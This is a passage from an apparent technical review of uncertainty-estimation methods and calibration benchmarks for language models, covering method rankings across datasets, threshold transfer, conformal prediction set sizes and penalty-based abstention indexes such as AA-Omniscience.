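| Lexical similarity (ROUGE-L) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| SAR | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Deg (entailment) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

With Stable LM, MSP and CCP tie for first place over all four datasets. Without MMLU, lexical similarity leads and MSP drops to last in the table. Mean token entropy is far behind at 0.34 on all four datasets, but without MMLU it rises to 0.42 and overtakes both MSP and CCP. On CoQA and TriviaQA alone, Deg leads with both Stable LM and Mistral, though with Mistral it is almost tied with SentenceSAR.

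GSM8k matters just as much for Deg. MSP and Deg tie when the average excludes GSM8k but includes MMLU, both scoring 0.45 for Stable LM and 0.48 for Mistral.

MSP would beat Deg with both models if multiple choice had more than about a third of the suite's weight. With Stable LM, Deg leads by 0.08 on the two free-form datasets, and MSP leads by 0.17 on MMLU. If MMLU has weight w and the free-form datasets share the rest, MSP wins when 0.17w > 0.08(1 − w), which means w > 0.32. With Mistral, Deg leads by 0.03 on the free-form datasets and MSP leads by 0.06 on MMLU, so the threshold is 0.33.

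The same calculation for GPT-4o-mini compares eccentricity with a form of verbalized confidence in which the model reasons first. Eccentricity leads by 0.085 on free-form questions and trails by 0.09 on MMLU, so the winner changes when multiple choice gets about half the weight. A developer who knows roughly what users will ask can learn more by weighting the published results to match than by relying on the suite's equal weighting.

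### Why datasets favour different methods

Multiple-choice questions favour MSP because each answer has only one wording, so the probability of the letter B is the probability of choosing option B. In a free-form answer, the model may give "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4. MSP then gives an uncertainty of 0.5, although the two wordings mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.9. Methods that group or compare samples can correct for this, but the correction doesn't help on multiple-choice questions.

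Answer length also affects which similarity measure works best. On short answers, Deg does better with an NLI model than with word overlap, while on the long solutions in GSM8k it does worse:

| Version of Deg | CoQA (Stable LM / Mistral) | TriviaQA (Stable LM / Mistral) | GSM8k (Stable LM / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI entailment | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.27 / 0.34 |
| Word overlap | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.36 / 0.42 |

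EigV shows the same reversal, but eccentricity does not. Perhaps the NLI model is poor at detecting whether one worked solution entails another, while word overlap at least reflects differences in the numbers. A suite that tested Deg only with an NLI model would therefore understate how well the method can perform on mathematics.

AUROC is imprecise when accuracy is near 0 or 1, as it was on GSM8K in Ou and colleagues' tests. Wang and Zhang's AUROC of 68.2 for GPT-5-mini on CoQA has a standard error of about 6 points because the model gave only 22 wrong answers, so a method that scored 75 on the same dataset might not be any better. LM-Polygraph's two base models had accuracies between 38% and 64% on MMLU and GSM8K, which is a more useful range.

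Wrong reference answers, like a judge's mistakes, distort evaluations more as models improve. If 2% of the references are wrong and a model is right 60% of the time, about 3% of its answers marked wrong are actually right. For a model that is right 95% of the time, that share rises to about 28%.

Ambiguous questions, such as the one about the Super Bowl, create the opposite problem, in which a right answer gets a high uncertainty score. Suppose a method has an AUROC of 0.85 on clear questions, but 20% of the right answers come from ambiguous questions and get the same scores as wrong answers. Its overall AUROC falls to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78. A method that scores each answer on its own and has an AUROC of 0.80 on both kinds of question would rank higher. Some researchers study ambiguous questions separately, for example with MAQA, a benchmark that *Why Don't You Know?* cites. LM-Polygraph's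 results don't separate ambiguous questions from clear ones.

Scores also depend on the subject of the questions. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that average AUROC on MMLU-Pro was more than 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. They describe the first group as reasoning tasks and the second as knowledge tasks, which is debatable for biology and health. The pattern held for all three kinds of uncertainty method they tested, so the mix of subjects seems to affect the methods' scores more than their ranking.

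### Eighty models on one dataset

Tao and colleagues' study covers the widest range of models, with 80 from Qwen3-0.6B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3 and Gemini. It compares three methods that need only one answer:

- a token-probability score equivalent to perplexity
- a numerical confidence stated by the model
- a linguistic score, for which another model, Llama 4 Maverick, reads the answer and rates how much it hedges with words such as "probably" or "might"

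In Tao and colleagues' comparison, the linguistic score was best on average, with an AUROC and ECE roughly 10% better than the next best method's. But when LM-Polygraph tested GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, a linguistic method had the lowest PRR of all 18 methods (0.23, against 0.37 to 0.44 for numerical confidence). The two linguistic methods differ, however. LM-Polygraph converts set phrases to numbers with a fixed table, while Tao and colleagues let the model write freely and have a strong model interpret the whole response.

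Llama 4 Maverick's uncertainty scores may reflect more than hedging. Small models often failed to follow the instructions or left out any expression of uncertainty, and Llama 4 Maverick tended to rate such responses as highly uncertain. Many of these responses were also wrong, so rating them as uncertain raised the AUROC. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they checked the judge's reliability only in a small experiment. The judge might also detect some wrong answers from what it learned in training. Rescoring the responses with the hedging words removed would show how much the result depends on those words.

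The comparison also disadvantages token probabilities. The model is prompted to give brief reasoning and expressions of confidence as well as an answer, and the perplexity score averages over the whole response. Much of the score therefore seems to reflect how predictable the reasoning was. The same problem probably lowered perplexity's AUROC in Ou and colleagues' tests. Token probabilities beat stated confidence when Amit and colleagues scored only the answer tokens. I therefore don't take the MMLU-Pro result as evidence that hedging is a better signal than the probability of the chosen option.

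Tao and colleagues' results for different versions of Qwen3 are more useful for judging LM-Polygraph's reliance on base models. Instruction tuning improved both AUROC and ECE for all three methods at every model size. In LM-Polygraph, by contrast, Deg had a lower PRR on the instruction-tuned models than on the base models. If both effects hold more widely, the base-model results make sample-diversity methods look too good compared with perplexity and stated confidence. Confirming this would require testing all of these methods on the base and tuned versions of the same model with the same prompt, which no study here does.

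Size mattered most among the smallest models. Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B often gave scores close to random, while the 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger ones. Vashurin and colleagues used models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, which are probably large enough for their scores to carry some information, at least with these three methods. Qwen3's reasoning mode improved results further, mainly in calibration. Averaged over all the models, reasoning improved AUROC only modestly.

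Many people run open models in quantized form, which compresses them by storing the weights with less precision. Quantization changed the scores by no more than about 5% in most of the Qwen3 tests. Perplexity and the linguistic score got slightly worse, while stated numerical confidence improved slightly in small models and got worse in larger ones. A developer can therefore probably use results from the unquantized model to choose among these methods, unless two of them have very close scores.

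The main comparison leaves out sample-diversity methods and uses only multiple-choice questions. Testing 80 models makes the averages depend less on any one model, but it doesn't show which method would win on open-ended questions.

### Thresholds and changed prompts

An uncertainty method can rank answers well and still fail in use if its threshold no longer fits the data. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested this with 19 methods on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. They chose thresholds on 500 labelled questions and applied them to 1,000 TriviaQA questions.

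If a threshold catches 80% of the wrong answers in the labelled set but only 65% in the test, the error is 15 percentage points. Bakman and colleagues average this error over all target shares from 0 to 100%. The table gives the average in percentage points, first for Llama and then for GPT-4o-mini. Natural Questions is another collection of factual questions.

| Method | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
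|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 3.0 / 5.5 | 9.3 / 3.5 | 10.3 / 4.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 / 6.0 | 6.5 / 2.9 | 7.3 / 4.5 |
| SAR | 2.8 / 6.8 | 5.9 / 2.3 | 10.7 / 7.7 |
| Deg | 4.1 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 5.1 | 16.9 / 14.2 |
| Eccentricity | 4.0 / 5.7 | 3.7 / 4.9 | 6.9 / 5.0 |
| LARS | 3.5 / 4.8 | 11.7 / 12.5 | 13.0 / 28.9 |
| P(True) | 3.5 / 12.3 | 8.7 / 16.3 | 25.5 / 20.0 |
| Verbalized confidence | 17.2 / 8.4 | 18.2 / 13.1 | 28.0 / 14.2 |

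Deg's thresholds transfer well from one set of factual questions to another, but poorly from mathematics, probably because sampled solutions to mathematics problems differ more in wording than short answers do, which shifts all of Deg's scores. LARS, which is trained on labelled answers and did very well on TriviaQA in TruthTorchLM's tests, had one of the largest errors with GPT-4o-mini when its threshold came from mathematics.

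Bakman and colleagues say that only semantic entropy, eccentricity and MARS, which weights tokens by their importance to the answer, stay at or below 10 points in every test. In their table, the version of eccentricity that scores individual answers does too, with a maximum of 9.8.

A method can have a low threshold error and still be bad at finding wrong answers. Random scores between 0 and 1 would have almost no threshold error, because a threshold that catches half of the wrong answers in one dataset would catch about half in any other. The measure is only useful for choosing among methods that already rank answers well.

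When tested on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini, 10 of the 16 methods had a smaller error with a threshold set on Natural Questions than with one set on TriviaQA. This may be because the model got fewer TriviaQA questions wrong, which left fewer wrong answers for setting the threshold. If so, a developer with a strong model may need far more than 500 labelled answers, even if they come from the task the model will be used on.

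Bakman and colleagues changed the prompts and measured PRR on TriviaQA and GSM8K. Adding three earlier questions and answers to the conversation had little effect on most methods, whether or not they were about the same subject. The main exception was an attention-based score, which performed worse. With GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K, adding earlier mathematics problems improved the methods based on token probabilities. One or two typos in the question made little difference.

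An instruction to sound confident did more harm. The prompt for Llama told it to avoid hesitation and answer "with conviction", and an automated search produced a similar prompt for GPT-4o-mini. PRR fell for many methods, most clearly for token-probability methods with GPT-4o-mini, while methods that compare samples were less affected. Bakman and colleagues treat this as an attack, but a company could easily put such an instruction in its own chatbot's prompt to make the answers sound decisive. Developers should therefore test the methods with the prompt their system will use.

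In the study's third test, Bakman and colleagues split long answers into claims and turned each claim into questions. The model then answered these questions, and scoring the new answers that matched the claim worked better than scoring the claim itself. Averaging over five questions per claim helped further. But PRR was lower on a dataset of 38 varied topics than on biographies, and lower on both than on short trivia answers. Bouchard and colleagues likewise found lower AUROCs on science and geography than on biographies, so a suite that uses only biographies probably makes claim-level scoring look easier than it is.

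### Combining methods when the winner changes

If the best method depends on the task, a developer might prefer to combine several. Bakman and colleagues combined all 19 methods, using 100 labelled answers to put the scores on a common scale. The table compares the PRR of three combinations with that of the best single method for each test.

| Method | TriviaQA (Llama / GPT-4o-mini) | GSM8K (Llama / GPT-4o-mini) |
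|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.72 / 0.69 |
| Plain average of rescaled scores | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.62 / 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.72 |
| Decision tree on calibrated scores | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.43 |

A plain average of the 19 methods gives the best result on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini but loses 0.10 on GSM8K with Llama, probably because more of the methods are weak there. The linear model can give weak methods less weight, and it matches or beats the best single method in all four tests. The decision tree does badly, perhaps because 100 examples are too few for it.

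These gains are useful, but running all 19 methods takes a lot of compute. The 100 labelled answers are meant to match the test data, so the linear model, like a threshold, could perform worse if users' questions changed. GPT-4o-mini judged all the answers, including its own, which could bias its results.

### Grading as a new task

*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* is a good test of whether rankings transfer, because it applies familiar methods to a task that the general suites don't include. Fourteen models graded students' answers to 14 questions in essay writing, chemistry, earth science, mathematics teaching and other subjects. The models ranged from Stable LM 2 1.6B to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model graded every answer five times with each of three kinds of prompt, and the benchmark counted a grade as right if it matched the human grade.

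The simplest methods measure only how much the five grades differ. Other methods compare the explanations that come with the grades, using word overlap, a natural language inference (NLI) model or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text).

The table shows the average rank of eight of the 14 methods. Lower is better, and the average over all 14 is 7.5. Stability means how little the order of the students' answers changes as the model grades them more times.

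| Method | Compares | AUROC rank | Stability rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the grades | Grades | 4.71 | 4.51 |
| Most frequent grade | Grades | 4.82 | 5.37 |
| Gap between the two most frequent grades | Grades | 5.20 | 6.58 |
| Number of different grades | Grades | 5.86 | 6.26 |
| Deg with word overlap | Explanations | 6.97 | 3.86 |
| Deg with an NLI model | Explanations | 7.66 | 7.01 |
| Deg with embeddings | Explanations | 8.32 | 4.92 |
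| Semantic entropy with an NLI model | Explanations | 9.95 | 12.84 |

All four methods that only count grades beat every method that compares explanations. This makes sense for a task with four or five possible grades. Two explanations may use different words to justify the same grade, or almost the same words to justify different ones. The method that counts disagreement about the grade also takes the least compute, since it needs no second model to compare texts.

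The ranking changes with the quality of the model. On two public datasets, methods that count grades did better with Stable LM 2 1.6B, the least accurate grader, while methods that compare explanations did better with Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate. The paper suggests that the stronger model's explanations were more coherent, so differences between them were more meaningful. It recommends switching to methods that compare explanations once accuracy is high enough, but it gives no threshold, and a comparison of two models can't establish one. If other strong models behave like Gemini 3 Flash, the overall ranking depends partly on how many weak models the benchmark includes.

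The ranks varied even more between questions than between models, and the kind of prompt made the least difference. Some of the variation between questions is probably due to chance, because the benchmark sampled only 60 to 150 students' answers per question. With 100 answers, half of them graded correctly, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05. A school that wants to use such a system should therefore start with the entropy of the grades and compare it with one explanation-based method on its own questions.

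### How widely each finding has been tested

Some findings recur with new models and tasks, while others rest on the two base models in LM-Polygraph's white-box tests.

| Finding | Support from other tests | Newest or largest models behind it |
|---|---|---|
| No method wins on every model and dataset | Wang and Zhang, Ou and colleagues, and the grading benchmark | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
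| Deg usually beats semantic entropy | Wang and Zhang, Ou and colleagues, and the grading benchmark | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Word overlap can beat an NLI model on long reasoning | The grading benchmark | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Token probabilities beat sample diversity on multiple choice | No direct test in the studies here | Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B |
| HUQ-MD is among the best methods for question answering | No direct test in the studies here | Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B |

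Deg's advantage over semantic entropy does not hold on GSM8k in LM-Polygraph, where semantic entropy scores 0.40 with Stable LM and 0.48 with Mistral, compared with 0.27 and 0.34 for Deg. Ou and colleagues' results differ between Qwen and Llama, and the grading benchmark's results differ between Stable LM and Gemini. Both differences suggest that model family and quality can matter as much as the task.

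The multiple-choice result has a clear explanation, and checking it on newer open models would take little compute because MSP requires only the probability of one short answer. HUQ-MD is harder to check on the strongest models because it requires their internal states.

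## Benchmarks that rank language models by the quality of their uncertainty

Benchmarks that rank models instead of methods measure uncertainty the same way across many models. Two early examples from 2024 are UBench and the benchmark by Ye and colleagues. Current measures include the calibration error reported with Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions) and indexes that subtract points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

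### Conformal prediction on multiple-choice questions

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) applied it to language models, and Ye and colleagues used it to rank them. For each model and dataset, the procedure has five steps:

1. Record the probability that the model gives to each option.
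2. On calibration questions, whose answers are known, score the right option by one minus its probability.
3. Choose a threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. With 5,000 calibration questions, as in Ye and colleagues' tests, this is the 4,501st-lowest score.
4. On each test question, keep every option with a score at or below the threshold.
5. Average the number of options kept. A larger average counts as more uncertainty.

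With a threshold of 0.85, two questions might turn out like this:

| Probabilities | Scores | Options kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.30, 0.80, 0.94, 0.96 | 2 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 3 |

The sets will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, however poor the model's probabilities are, because a weak model's sets include more options. The guarantee requires the calibration and test questions to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source, so a threshold fitted to trivia questions carries no guarantee for legal questions.

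Ye and colleagues used 10,000 questions for each of five tasks: general knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension, predicting how an event continues (HellaSwag), choosing a reply in a dialogue and choosing a summary. Every question had six options, two of which ("I don't know" and "None of the above") were never correct. The table gives the averages for the main comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Average set size |
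|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 2.17 |
| Yi-6B | 69.0% | 2.36 |
| Gemma-7B | 65.7% | 2.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 2.43 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.4% | 2.56 |
| Qwen-7B | 59.9% | 2.63 |
| InternLM-7B | 49.3% | 3.41 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5% | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 45.9% | 3.13 |
| MPT-7B | 27.2% | 3.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 3.75 |

A more accurate model can be less certain on individual tasks, but the rankings by average accuracy and average set size are almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97. InternLM-7B drops from seventh on accuracy to ninth on set size, and the two models below it each move up one place.

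### How accuracy affects set size

Set size follows accuracy so closely because the threshold depends on how often the model ranks the right answer near the top. Suppose models A and B both assign probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 to the options of every question. The right answer is A's first choice 72% of the time and among its top two 92% of the time. It is among B's top two only 75% of the time and among B's top three 95% of the time. A then gets sets of two options and B gets sets of three, although their probabilities are identical. If A instead assigned 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 every time, the threshold would adjust and its sets would still have two options.

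Ye and colleagues consider it an advantage that set size takes accuracy into account, while entropy does not. When they used entropy to set the size of InternLM-7B's answer sets on MMLU, the sets included the right answer for only 83% of questions. That is a good reason to prefer conformal prediction for building answer sets. But because set size depends on accuracy, a small average set size may show only that the model answers more questions correctly, which accuracy measures more directly.

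Another problem is that the benchmark treats "I don't know" like any other wrong option. A model that guessed at random among the four possible answers would need sets of 3.6 options on average to include the right answer 90% of the time. On summaries, InternLM-7B got 34% of the questions right, which is better than guessing, but its sets averaged 4.47 options. Since only four options could be right, many of its sets must have included "I don't know" or the other extra option, "None of the above".

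Ye and colleagues also found that instruction tuning tends to make prediction sets larger. This happened with the Llama-2 models even when the tuned and base versions had the same prompt format. The result is compatible with the improvements Tao and colleagues saw in Qwen3 after tuning, because set size is a different measure from AUROC and calibration, and the models are from different generations.

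The procedure is hard to extend to open-ended questions. On TriviaQA, Ye and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and built the sets from these samples. Llama-2-13B's sets were smaller on average than Qwen-72B's (2.40 answers against 2.63), but they contained a correct answer less often (84% against 89%). Because coverage differed, the smaller sets are not evidence that Llama-2-13B was more certain.

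### UBench's ten confidence intervals

*UBench* gives the model a question and a proposed answer, which may be right or wrong, and has it choose one of ten confidence intervals, from 0–10% to 90–100%. This tests how well a model rates a given answer, which may differ from how well it rates its own. The questions come from 24 datasets covering knowledge, language, understanding and reasoning. The overall score is the average of four calibration errors, including ECE and MCE, so lower is better.

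GPT-4o ranked first of 20 models with a score of 25.9 (lower is better). Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest expected calibration error (13.0, against 13.6 for GPT-4o) but ranked sixth overall. Larger models were not reliably better. For example, Llama-3.1-70B scored 34.6, worse than the 8-billion-parameter version at 32.1.

The middle of this ranking is not reliable. GPT-4 came ninth with a score of 30.1, but it was tested on a third of the questions to save money. In the temperature tests, which used a fifth of the questions, it scored 26.8 at the lowest temperature, which would have put it third.

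Changing the prompt can also reverse the ranking of two models. UBench's standard prompt gives the model a role and tells it to reason step by step. The table shows the overall score with and without these parts.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GLM4-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.1 | 28.8 |
| Without the role | 32.7 | 29.8 |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 30.3 | 33.9 |
| Without either | 32.1 | 39.7 |

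Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt improves GLM4-flash's calibration but worsens GPT-4's. Raising the temperature from almost zero to 0.8 also had opposite effects on the two models, improving GLM4-flash's score from 28.8 to 22.3 and worsening GPT-4's from 26.8 to 31.9.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by experts in many subjects. Each model gives an answer and states its confidence, and OpenAI's o3-mini checks the answer against the reference. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports accuracy and root-mean-square calibration error. The latter resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging, so large gaps count for more. Scale Labs calls the calibration error an important metric but ranks models by accuracy alone.

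An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists these results from February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |

The last column shows how much the calibration error depends on accuracy. A model that stated 90% confidence on every question would have an error of 85 if it got 5% right, but 45 if it got 45% right. Its error and accuracy would add up to 90 either way. In November 2026, the leaderboard listed both numbers for 53 entries, and for 46 of them the sum was between 75 and 100. When the exam first appeared, errors were above 80. Much of the fall since then could have come from models getting more questions right while staying about as confident.

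Some differences can't be explained this way. Two entries have accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44% but calibration errors of 20 and 51. The second is Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a third-party list. A user would have much more reason to trust the first model's stated confidence, yet the two are ranked next to each other.

The way the exam's creators chose the questions also inflates the calibration errors of older models. Experts could submit a question only if several leading models had failed it or, on multiple choice, had done no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 of them wrong. If the exam includes only those 100, the model's calibration error on it is 90 percentage points. The selection didn't use newer models, so the effect on them should be weaker, though they may fail many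 of the same questions.

Wrong reference answers raise the calibration error too, because a model that answers correctly with high confidence is marked wrong and counts as overconfident. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's team partly replicated this finding and now maintains a revised version of the exam, HLE-Rolling.

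Stated confidence depends on the prompt, but two models can keep the same ranking when the wording changes. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini on the factual questions in PopQA. The prompts stated different rewards for right answers and for abstaining, and some added guidance on how the model should behave. GPT-5 mini had a much lower ECE and Brier score in every matched comparison. GPT-4 and GLM4-flash did change places in UBench, but they were initially only 1.4 points apart. A gap as large as 20 versus 51 would probably persist through most changes to the prompt.

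### Penalties for wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, tests whether models decline questions they can't answer. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions in 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong. They gain one point for a right answer, lose one for a wrong answer, and get zero for an abstention or a partly correct answer. The index is the average score multiplied by 100.

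In the first results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus led the index with 4.8 because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that never answered would have come fourth.

By November 2026, scores were much higher, even though Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had removed questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

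This order depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer costs λ points, answering with confidence p earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of one, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. Carbon's published score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable got 68% right and 22% wrong. Other penalties would give these scores for the same answers:

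| Penalty | Confidence needed to answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 59 | 68 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 56 | 57 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 40 | −20 | 0 |

Fable leads if the penalty is below about 0.54. A penalty that low could suit someone who is brainstorming and will check everything, while a penalty of four or more seems closer to medical advice. Both models might have abstained more often if they had known the penalty was four, so the last row is unfair, particularly to Fable. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a test of models that take images and video, avoids this problem by stating the rules in the prompt. In one condition, a right answer earns three points and a wrong one loses one, and the model should answer if it is more than 25% confident. In the other, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four,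 and the model should answer if it is more than 80% confident. But the test also counts a badly formatted or unfinished response as an abstention, so some technical failures look like caution.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. The rate is easy to misread because a model with a lower rate can give more wrong answers. A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 abstentions has a rate of 80%, while one with 20 right, 40 wrong and 40 abstentions has a rate of 50%. A model can also lower its rate by declining to answer more questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%. Given its size, it probably couldn't answer most of the questions, and it presumably declined nearly all of those.

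Artificial Analysis weighs the same results differently in its overall Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. A model that never answered would get 5 of these 15 points. GPT-5, with its original accuracy of 39% and hallucination rate of 81%, would get 4.9.

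Developers can also change how often a model abstains. The Beam model's developers devoted about 3% of its reinforcement learning to tasks that teach it when to abstain, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes as moving the model along a frontier between accuracy and abstention. They report the rates of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately because a single index may not show where a model is on that frontier. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also recommends reporting abstention rates. It gives the example of two models that both have an accuracy of 85%, although one abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%. If accuracy covers only the questions they answer, the first model gets 81% of all questions right and the second 51%.

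Even these three rates don't show whether a cautious model is better at identifying its errors or only uses a stricter threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes learning a more informative score from calibrating it and from choosing a threshold. To separate these operations, a ranking would need a confidence score for every answer, including those the model would normally withhold. It could then compare models by AUROC or at equal abstention rates.

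### When the uncertainty method changes the order

A few studies contain enough data to test whether a model's rank depends on the uncertainty method. Ye and colleagues averaged two scoring rules for conformal prediction. The one in the worked example is called LAC. The other, APS, adds up the probabilities from the most likely option down to the option being scored, so 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 become 0.70, 0.90, 0.96 and 1.00. The two rules disagree about the best model on HellaSwag:

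| Model | Accuracy | Set size with LAC | Set size with APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 91.0% | 1.01 (1st) | 3.03 (6th) |
| Yi-6B | 76.5% | 1.53 (2nd) | 2.22 (1st) |

Ye and colleagues use this pair as an example of an accurate model with high uncertainty, but only the APS results support that. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.97 on most questions, its APS scores on those questions are also 0.97, and the threshold has to be at least that high. A question with probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 then keeps three options. With APS, Qwen-14B's sets contained the right answer 99% of the time instead of the required 90%, so they were larger than necessary. Averaging the results of the two rules makes this harder to see. Changing the required coverage affected the comparison less, since the three Llama-2 models stayed in the same order at every level tested.

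UBench compared its own method with four others on two models. The table gives the ECE on SWAG, another test of predicting what happens next.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| UBench's confidence intervals | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Conformal prediction | 36.5 | 32.9 |
| Stated confidence combined with repeated answers | 52.1 | 44.7 |
| A calibration method from 2017 | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of the network) | 26.3 | 44.0 |

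Llama 3 looks better calibrated with three of the methods and Mistral with the other two. These results come from only three samples of 100 questions, and the differences for conformal prediction and stated confidence are within the margins of error. On the other dataset, Cosmos QA, Llama 3 was better with four methods, and the two models were practically tied with conformal prediction.

Ou and colleagues' results on TriviaQA provide stronger evidence. Qwen3-4B had a much higher AUROC than Llama 3.2 3B with P(True) but a lower one with Deg, which compares samples. The better choice between these two models therefore depends on which uncertainty method someone plans to use.
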